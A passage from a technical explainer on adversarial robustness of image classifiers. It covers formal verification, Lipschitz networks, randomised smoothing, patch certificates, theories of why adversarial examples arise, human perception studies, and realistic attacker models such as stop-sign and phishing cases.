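These ranges can be too wide. For example, a toy network could take one input x between −1 and 1 and output 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), where a positive output means "ship". Each subtracted term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest lower bound on the output is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the verifier cannot certify the label. That bound is too low because the two terms are never both 1. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, one term is zero in each half, so the output is at least 0.5 and the verifier can certify the label.

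Bounding without splitting is fast and, if done correctly, never certifies an unstable label, but it may fail to certify a stable one. Splitting can make the answer exact, but it can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases when n units could each be active or inactive. The leading tools therefore compute bounds first and split only where necessary.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a contest between these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds computed on graphics processors with splitting. The largest image classifier in the contest was VGG16, an older ImageNet model with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. VGG16 is far larger than the networks that exact methods could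 handle in 2019, but 18 queries do not establish a certified accuracy for ImageNet.

Transformers, the design behind most current multimodal models, are much further from verification. The contest's two vision transformers had only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and labelled about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For pixel changes of up to 1/255, with 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. ACT's result calls for some caution because the test's designers had removed most images with adversarial examples, and they warn that the test may not expose tools that issue false proofs.

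False proofs are a practical worry because verifiers are software and can have bugs. The competition organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one answer from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with limited precision, so rounding can put a score very close to the boundary on either side, depending on the machine. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output their proofs so that other programs can check them.

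Designers can also build a network so that a bound is easy to compute. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. In that case, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, the label cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is about 0.49, and computing it takes a single run of the network. It is hard to keep L small without severely weakening the model. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which shrinks the radius to nearly zero. Designers usually hold every layer's constant at 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

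Most such networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8 percent better than earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with gains that had not yet levelled off. They had to leave out attention, the central component of transformers, because it has no simple Lipschitz bound.

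### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, classify the result with the network, repeat this many times and return the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier. The method doesn't require analysing the underlying network, so the network can be of any size or design.

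Suppose the network labels a fraction p of the noisy copies "ship". An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The distance the cloud can move before "ship" loses its majority depends on the shape of the region that the network labels "ship". We know only that this region contains a fraction p of the original cloud.

The proof therefore assumes the least favourable shape. This turns out to be a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "ship" on one side, so that the attacker's change carries the cloud straight towards the boundary. Along that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse. For the "ship" side to hold a share p of the cloud, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. After a move of length ‖δ‖₂ towards it, the remaining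 distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂, and "ship" keeps more than half the votes as long as this is positive. The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula gives the largest radius that p alone can guarantee. Any perturbation longer than R would change the answer of some network with the same p.

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. For a 224×224 colour image with 150,528 values, an attacker who spreads this budget evenly can change each value by 0.58 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or 0.38 of one grey level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it could not record this change. The attacker can also make larger changes to fewer values, such as changing one value by 148 levels or about 22,000 values by one level each. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 lets every value change by 4 levels, over ten times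 as much as the even spread.

The noise is far larger than any change the certificate covers. At σ = 0.25, it typically shifts a pixel value by about 64 levels, and its total length is around 97, while the certified radius is only 0.58. A network can tolerate this much noise because random changes mostly cancel out, whereas deliberately chosen ones add up.

In practice p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that the resulting radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a 2019 graphics card. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p stays slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

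The classifier in the theorem also differs from the program that someone would run. For everyday predictions, the program uses far fewer copies and abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. An attacker can make the program abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius, even though the theorem's classifier would still return the same label.

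A larger σ extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show that the best σ varies widely from image to image, so any single setting loses accuracy at either small or large radii. They use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each picture. The theorem still holds as long as that choice is stable, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. This method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 by a relative 17.1 percent. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it required about 60 percent more computation per prediction.

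### Masks that cover a patch

Verification budgets and smoothing radii are of little use against an adversarial patch, a region whose content the attacker controls freely, because a patch may change a few hundred pixels from black to white. But the patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so a defender can certify against it by covering parts of the image.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic construction. The defender chooses masks so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. Nine overlapping masks of 96×96 pixels are enough for a 32×32 patch, which covers 2 percent of a 224×224 image. The model labels the whole image and each of the nine masked copies, and the system raises a warning if any of the ten labels differ.

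Suppose that a model labels all nine masked copies of a clean photograph of a stop sign "stop sign", and an attacker adds a patch that makes the model label the whole image "speed limit". One of the masks covers the patch, so the attacked image with that mask is identical to the clean image with the same mask. The model must therefore label it "stop sign", which differs from "speed limit", so the system raises a warning. The argument works for any content inside the patch.

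This guarantees detection. PatchCleanser, an earlier defence, uses the same idea to recover the correct label by applying masks in pairs. If the model labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, then on the attacked image, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label with any second mask. If another mask gives a wrong label, adding the mask that hides the patch changes it to the correct one. The program can therefore identify the correct label by checking which one stays the same under every second mask.

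The weak point is the condition on the clean image. Each mask in the example hides 18 percent of the picture, and if one hides the object, the model may label that copy differently. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best earlier detectors failed to certify about a quarter of ImageNet photographs. Their method, HiCert, also certifies an image if the model has low confidence in every wrong label it gives the masked copies, and it warns about low-confidence labels at run time. For patches covering 2 percent of the image, this reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

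### How many images researchers can certify

The table gives recent results for verification and smoothing. The last column gives the accuracy under attack of the best RobustBench model with the same budget, if there is one.

| Test | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Best model under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Verification | 83.5 | 66.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Verification | 57.2 | 35.5 | 75.3 |
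| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Verification | 41.9 | 28.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2 | 62.8 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing | 79 | 74 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Smoothing | 79 | 64 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | Smoothing | 68 | 29 | – |

The verification figures come from networks that the VNN-COMP organisers included as difficult cases. TinyImageNet has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. The smoothing figures come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They clean each noisy copy with an image-generation model before classifying it, and train the classifier on that model's worst errors. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5 and 12 percent at radius 3.0, so progress has been considerable. But the new ImageNet figures rest on only 100 photographs,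 so they are uncertain by about nine points either way. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from an older network design that Hedayatnia and colleagues used for comparison, and a larger network might do better.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is about 40 points below the best result under attack. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3 percent of the images, so most of the gap must come from the network, whose training made it easy to verify and left it with a clean accuracy of 57.2 percent. At 2/255 the time limit matters more. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images for the wider network and 6.6 percent for the standard one. The wider network may well be more robust.

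### What the proof leaves open

A certificate proves that a model's label for one image stays the same under every perturbation in a given set. It does not prove that the label is correct, because the condition f(x + δ) = f(x) does not include the correct label y. If a model confidently labels a stop sign "speed limit", a certificate guarantees that it will give the same wrong label under all of those perturbations. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the model is used, and that no current approach is close to doing this. Certified accuracy does measure correctness, but only on test images that people have already labelled.

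The set S has to contain the attacks that matter, but the proof does not show whether it does. Brightening every pixel of a 224×224 photograph by one level produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.52, well outside the radius of 0.58 in the worked example. A mask certificate for one 32×32 patch does not cover two patches or a slightly larger patch.

The proof also does not cover other images. A certified accuracy of 74 percent is an average over a test set, and it predicts the average for new photographs only if they come from the same source. With smoothing or a Lipschitz network, an operator can compute a new radius for each new image. If an attacker has already altered the image, the radius still shows that the original would have received the same label, provided the original lies within it. With the mask detectors, checking whether an image is certified requires its true label, so once the system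 is in use, nobody can tell whether the guarantee covers a new image that raises no warning.

A classifier can be perfectly stable and still useless. One that labels every picture "ship" never changes its label, so it has a valid certificate for every image at every radius. Its Lipschitz constant is 0. Under smoothing, every noisy copy gets the same label, so p = 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius, although a program that estimates p from samples would report a finite one.

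A model that gives every image the same label has a certified accuracy of only 10 percent on CIFAR-10 at every radius, because the ten classes are equally common. The score can be misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the others. If 1 percent of the scans in a medical test set contain a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" has a certified accuracy of 99 percent at any radius but misses every tumour. A certified score therefore needs to be read alongside the model's clean accuracy on each class.

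### When a probability is enough

A weaker notion of robustness drops the words "for every". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of an image as the probability that the model still labels it correctly after a random perturbation:

PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn from a stated distribution

A classifier can be robust on a picture in one sense but not the other. For the linear classifier's ship picture, the probabilistic robustness to random changes of 8 levels per value is practically 1, yet a chosen perturbation of the same size changes the label to "frog".

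When the most common label is correct, the share p is the underlying network's probabilistic robustness to Gaussian noise. The smoothing theorem converts p into a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier. The 0.1 percent in Cohen and colleagues' procedure is the chance that an unlucky sample gave too large a radius. It does not mean that one perturbation in a thousand will succeed.

Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it, and it improved worst-case robustness as well. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unperturbed images but improved worst-case robustness less, so a developer who cares only about random disturbances may prefer them.

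Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic notion more relevant to practice, because many applications only need the risk of error to stay below an acceptable level. That is reasonable for sensor noise, compression or dust on a lens, where nobody chooses the disturbance and engineers can measure how it is distributed. The acceptable level must also account for how often the system is used. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of error on each, will err about once every nine hours. The probability is the wrong measure against an attacker who can compute gradients, because the attacker does not draw perturbations at random and needs only one that works.

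## What small-perturbation errors show about what a model has learned

Adversarial examples can matter even when no attacker is expected, because they may show that a model relies on something other than what people mean by the label, and such a model can fail in ordinary use. For example, a program that recognises skin cancer partly by a faint texture from one clinic's camera may start missing cancers when the clinic buys a new camera.

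*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons for concern. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that classifiers do not learn the concepts that determine the correct label. They compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade that holds up on natural images but proves fake on inputs that almost never occur naturally. Whether the errors support that conclusion depends on what causes them.

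### Many small pieces of evidence

Goodfellow and colleagues' own explanation gives this conclusion little support, because a model can be fragile without relying on anything irrelevant. They argue that networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of clean digits, and 99 percent after a gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25. People see nothing in the attack pattern to do with 3s or 7s, but each of the model's weights may reflect real evidence, since ink in some places is more common in 3s.

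### Useful features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models are fragile because they use patterns that do predict the label but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

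E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose every ship photograph contained a faint checkerboard that shifted each pixel by one grey level, and every frog photograph contained the reverse pattern. A classifier that measured only the checkerboard would be perfectly accurate, but an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels could reverse the pattern in any picture. The attacker could not erase a ship's hull with changes that small. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not steer a network toward using the hull rather than the checkerboard.

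To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training picture, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored it under the new label. To a person, the pictures look like normal photographs with wrong labels, such as a frog labelled "ship". In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In another, they used a fixed rule that moved each class to another one, such as all frogs to "ship". For each version, they trained a fresh network on the relabelled pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes.

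| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, true labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed pictures, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score about 10 percent. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only the visible shapes would label every frog a ship and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7 percent, so the perturbations must have contained information that also helps classify normal photographs.

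Some of that information may be less alien than it seems. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argues that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. When the labels are random, the visible object doesn't predict the label, so even a faint trace helps. Goh attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 percent accuracy to these traces. The objection is weaker against the fixed-rule version, where the traces compete with a full-strength object that points to a different class.

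A related experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested it with pixel changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features, which would explain the gap, so nobody has yet shown how robust a network becomes when those features are fully removed.

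### Errors that carry no such features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that work on one network and teach other networks nothing. The attack lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x′, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, true label)

Here f is the network under attack, x′ is the perturbed image, and the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The attack looks for a perturbation that fools f but leaves the other ten correct. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled f 98.6 percent of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD did. But only 0.8 percent of its examples fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1 percent for PGD.

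Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A new network trained on the PGD images gave 23.7 percent of test photographs their true label and 40.4 percent the label that the fixed rule assigns to the visible object. For a network trained on the new kind, the figures were 2.5 and 75.9 percent, so it had learned the visible shapes and almost nothing else. Even with PGD, the visible shapes had more influence than the perturbations, which suggests that the 43.7 percent that Ilyas and colleagues reported depends a good deal on the attack settings.

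Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10 percent of the training labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. A deep network was trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones. Changes of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, because it had already learned the right rule. Further training bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled examples.

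Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that as long as some do, fixing the bugs will not solve the problem. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples fail to transfer, which fits their view that attacks transfer when networks share features. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the same difficulty for attributing all adversarial examples to quirks of training. Separately trained models often make the same mistake on the same adversarial example, and accidental quirks would be unlikely to produce such agreement.

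Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit a quirk of one network, which they call a bug, and how often they manipulate features. They attacked one network, then showed the original and attacked images to four others trained in the same way. They compared the change in the four networks' average output with the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes, and counted an attack as a bug if the change was small. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while larger attacks mostly manipulated features. The two kinds also respond differently to shifting, flipping or slightly rotating the image. At a budget of 16/255, about 95 percent of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label after such changes, whereas about 86 percent of examples built by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label.

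So the smallest perturbations, which make the most striking demonstrations, are often the weakest evidence about what a model has learned.

### Interference between stored features

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Inside a network, each layer describes the image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature such as "has wheels" as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

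aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

When features overlap, each active feature adds a small false signal to the others, and the sum of these signals is called interference. Suppose the "ship" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. An ordinary photograph that fully activates three of them produces a false ship signal of 0.3, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 produces a false signal of 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as strong as the signal from a real ship.

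In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In real image classifiers, they could not control superposition or measure it directly, so as a proxy they measured how accurately a second network could break the activations down into separate features. The second network was more accurate on adversarially trained classifiers. Adversarial images made with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last layer as clean images did.

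Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also began with artificial data. When their network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD found almost exactly the perturbations predicted from the overlaps between features. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks. Strongly correlated inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

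The evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted which other classes an attack would disturb (a correlation of 0.89), but clean accuracy was only 58.7 percent. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues call it sufficient but not necessary. These results fit the second view better, although superposition in earlier layers could make the models vulnerable in ways the test did not measure.

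If interference is the cause, a network may have a good representation of ships but store it too close to those of other things. Interference would also make transfer harder to interpret. Crawford and colleagues treat an attack that affects several networks as evidence of features in the data, but networks trained on similar data could instead share a pattern of interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference also explains the experiment with "wrong" labels, because the perturbations would consist of combinations of useful features. No experiment so far clearly distinguishes their explanation from that of Ilyas and colleagues.

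### What the perturbations do to people

If perturbations that fool networks had no effect on people, that would suggest that networks and people rely on different things in an image. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitates the blur of the eye, and allowed large changes of up to 32/255 per pixel. Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

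People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. To check that this wasn't just damage to the image, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same perturbations upside down, which caused fewer mistakes. They also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and people chose the attacker's class more often than chance. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which errors rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Given unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. A small difference remained for cats and dogs (13.5 percent errors against 8.9 percent), perhaps because the perturbations hid useful parts of the picture.

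Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller perturbations and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", for example, and chose the more cat-like one. When each pixel could change by at most 2 levels, they agreed with the networks 52 percent of the time, reliably above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations agreed 85.3 percent of the time. People seem to be sensitive to some of the same patterns as the networks but to give them very little weight.

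People and networks agree even less on images that look like nonsense. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give such an image. In one experiment, about 90 percent of participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant had matched the machine on only about 10 percent of images, where chance was 2 percent. In their own test, participants chose from four labels, so chance was 25 percent. Agreement with the machine was 49.8 percent when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5 percent when those labels also fitted the image's colours and shapes.

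Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those computed on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people animal pictures for 200 milliseconds and gave them nine possible answers. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

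A budget of 30 is large. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour picture, it changes each pixel value by about 20 levels. These images also may not be fooling people. When the method started from random noise instead of a photograph, people still chose the intended animal 70 percent of the time. A perturbation of this size can evidently produce a recognisable animal by itself, so someone who reports a cat may be describing the new picture correctly.

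### Does fragility mean that the concept is wrong?

The argument that a fragile model has learned the wrong concept starts from the premise that a small perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows. This is usually true at small budgets, though the human check of attacked CIFAR-10 images described earlier found exceptions. If the model's answer changes when what the picture shows does not, the answer must also depend on something else, but this might be a quirk of one set of parameters rather than a wrong concept.

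The remaining premise, that a model has not learned a concept if it depends on something else, is the weak one. Nakkiran's black-and-white network learned the right rule, then added small exceptions where it gives the wrong answer. A network with superposition may represent ships well and still confuse them with many weakly active features. The perturbations also slightly influence people, but we don't conclude from this that people haven't learned what a cat is. The difference between 52 and 85 percent is large, but it is one of degree.

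The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that ordinary networks rely heavily on patterns that people barely use. Whether that is a fault depends on what the labels are used for. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. If every future photograph comes from the same source as the training set, a model that uses such patterns is accurate. But the user of the skin-cancer program wants it to keep working when the camera changes, so they have good reason to worry about which patterns it uses.

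### Does stability mean that the concept is right?

Developers who remove the fragility may have removed only the bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, protects specifically against bugs. Earlier researchers had credited the method with teaching networks more robust features. Robust accuracy can therefore rise while the network keeps using much the same features.

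Adversarial training does change the features, but it selects them by how hard they are to alter within the pixel budget. A visible cue can pass that test and still be the wrong cue. When Elsayed and colleagues prepared their pet pictures, they threw out those with large green lawns, because almost all of them showed dogs. A classifier that learned "lawn means dog" would be very stable, since no change of 8 levels removes a lawn, and it would get a cat on a lawn wrong every time. Adversarial training might even strengthen such a habit by taking away subtler cues that compete with it. (An agent can likewise pursue the wrong goal competently.)

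There is good evidence that robust networks use more human-like features on the whole. Gaziv and colleagues' result is the strongest, because people chose the intended animal from nine options and the images from ordinary networks provide a direct comparison. But the match is incomplete. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a comparable robust network did for their answers to change as much. More robustness also didn't always bring a closer match. Images from networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 disrupted people's answers more than images from networks trained with a budget of 10.

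Other changes to a network can bring it closer to human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, and a network built on attention, as transformers are. When asked which picture looked more like the target class, people chose the attention network's images by a clear margin. The attention network also relied somewhat more on shape, as opposed to texture, than the convolutional one.

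## Whether real attackers are limited to small pixel changes

A defence against small pixel changes protects a system only from attackers who make small pixel changes. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that such attackers are hard to find. They surveyed the literature on defences and found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may add any perturbation within an ℓp budget. Many of these papers described their work as a contribution to security. The case against that description runs roughly as follows:

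1. A defence improves security only if it stops something that a real attacker would want to do and could do.
2. The usual rules come closest to describing an attacker who must keep the altered image indistinguishable from an original that someone else chose.
3. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that faces such an attacker, and found no compelling case.
4. Attackers with more freedom have cheaper and more reliable options, which defences against small perturbations do not stop.
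5. Those defences often raise the error rate on ordinary images, and attackers can exploit ordinary errors too.

They conclude that unless we know what attackers can do, more robustness "has no clear relationship to security".

The claim that no system faces such an attacker rests on a 2018 search that found no examples, so one good example would overturn it. An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. On CIFAR-10, this would take about 16 tries on average against the leading robust model on RobustBench (6.4 percent clean error) and 200 against the best undefended model (0.5 percent).

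Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagrees with his colleagues here. He argues that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over to other models. On his view, developers should choose a model by estimating how often attackers will turn up. The leaderboard figures allow a rough version of that estimate. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed, and suppose that the attack always fools the undefended model. The two models make equally many errors when

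0.064(1 − q) + 0.247q = 0.005(1 − q) + q

which gives q ≈ 0.073. If attackers supply fewer than about one input in fourteen, the undefended model makes fewer errors. But errors differ in cost. If a mistake that an attacker chose does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the robust model is the better choice once about one input in 1,300 is an attack.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

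| Attacker's limit | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving change | Any change, if the input still shows the same thing | Pirates crop or refilm a pay-per-view broadcast to get past copyright-matching software |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A phishing page has to pass for a real login page |
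| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spammers build images from scratch that show their advertisement and evade the filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirates have no reason to be subtle, because their viewers want to watch the boxing match and will put up with an odd border around it. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a picture contains a hot dog, had even more freedom. They fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any knowledge of machine learning.

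Phishing, which is not among Gilmer and colleagues' examples, comes closest to a real case in which attackers are limited to small pixel changes. Some security tools take a screenshot of a web page and compare it with known login pages. According to Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, an entry in the security vendor's catalogue of phishing techniques, a faint blur or colour shift that people do not notice is often enough to defeat the comparison. But victims do not have the real page beside the fake, so the fake only has to look right. The phishing kits that make these faint changes also change layouts, backgrounds and logos outright. *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me* (2024) describes logos that get past the best visual phishing detectors, on the principle that users overlook large changes to a logo if its meaning stays the same. For a logo made of text, a different font can be enough,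 so phishers could still use this method if faint colour shifts stopped working.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities later looked for attackers who use the methods of the research literature. They also could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators are unlikely to find a successful attack that nobody can see. It still fits the simpler explanation that attackers stop looking once an easy method works.

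### Four ways to defeat a stop sign

The most common motivating example in this literature is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. An attacker who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping has several options.

| Method | Cost and skill | Reliability | What a pixel-level defence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint computed pattern over the whole sign | A substitute model, expertise and a full-size print | Depends on light, angle, distance and the car's model | Helps if the change that reaches the camera stays within the budget |
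| Computed stickers | Similar expertise, smaller print | Depends on the same conditions, but high contrast helps | Guarantees nothing, because stickers change pixels by far more than 8 levels |
| Bag over the sign | A bag | Works on any car while the bag stays on | Nothing |
| Knocking the sign over | Some force | Works on any car until someone repairs the sign | Nothing |

The physical attack that papers usually cite used stickers on a stop sign, which Gilmer and colleagues described as far from subtle. The attack still took much more effort than covering the sign with a bag. An attacker could also knock the sign down, which requires no machine learning and works in any light, and strong winds already do this without an attacker.

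If an attacker covers a stop sign with a bag, even a perfect classifier would report no stop sign, because none is visible. Only something outside the classifier can prevent an accident, such as a map that lists the sign or a rule that makes the car slow down at junctions. Designers need such safeguards anyway because signs fall over, and a safeguard that handles a missing sign should also handle one that the model overlooks.

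A subtle attack has two advantages over knocking a sign down. The authorities will repair a fallen sign, while a faint pattern might stay up for months, and the attacker can deny having done anything. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers would value both advantages. But the pattern doesn't have to be indistinguishable from a clean sign to last. It could look like dirt or graffiti, which allows much larger changes than a limit of 8 levels per pixel.

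### Tests on commercial cars

Most attacks on road signs have targeted research models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The researchers designed speed-limit signs without access to the internals of a car's sign reader, and the printed signs consistently fooled it in real driving.

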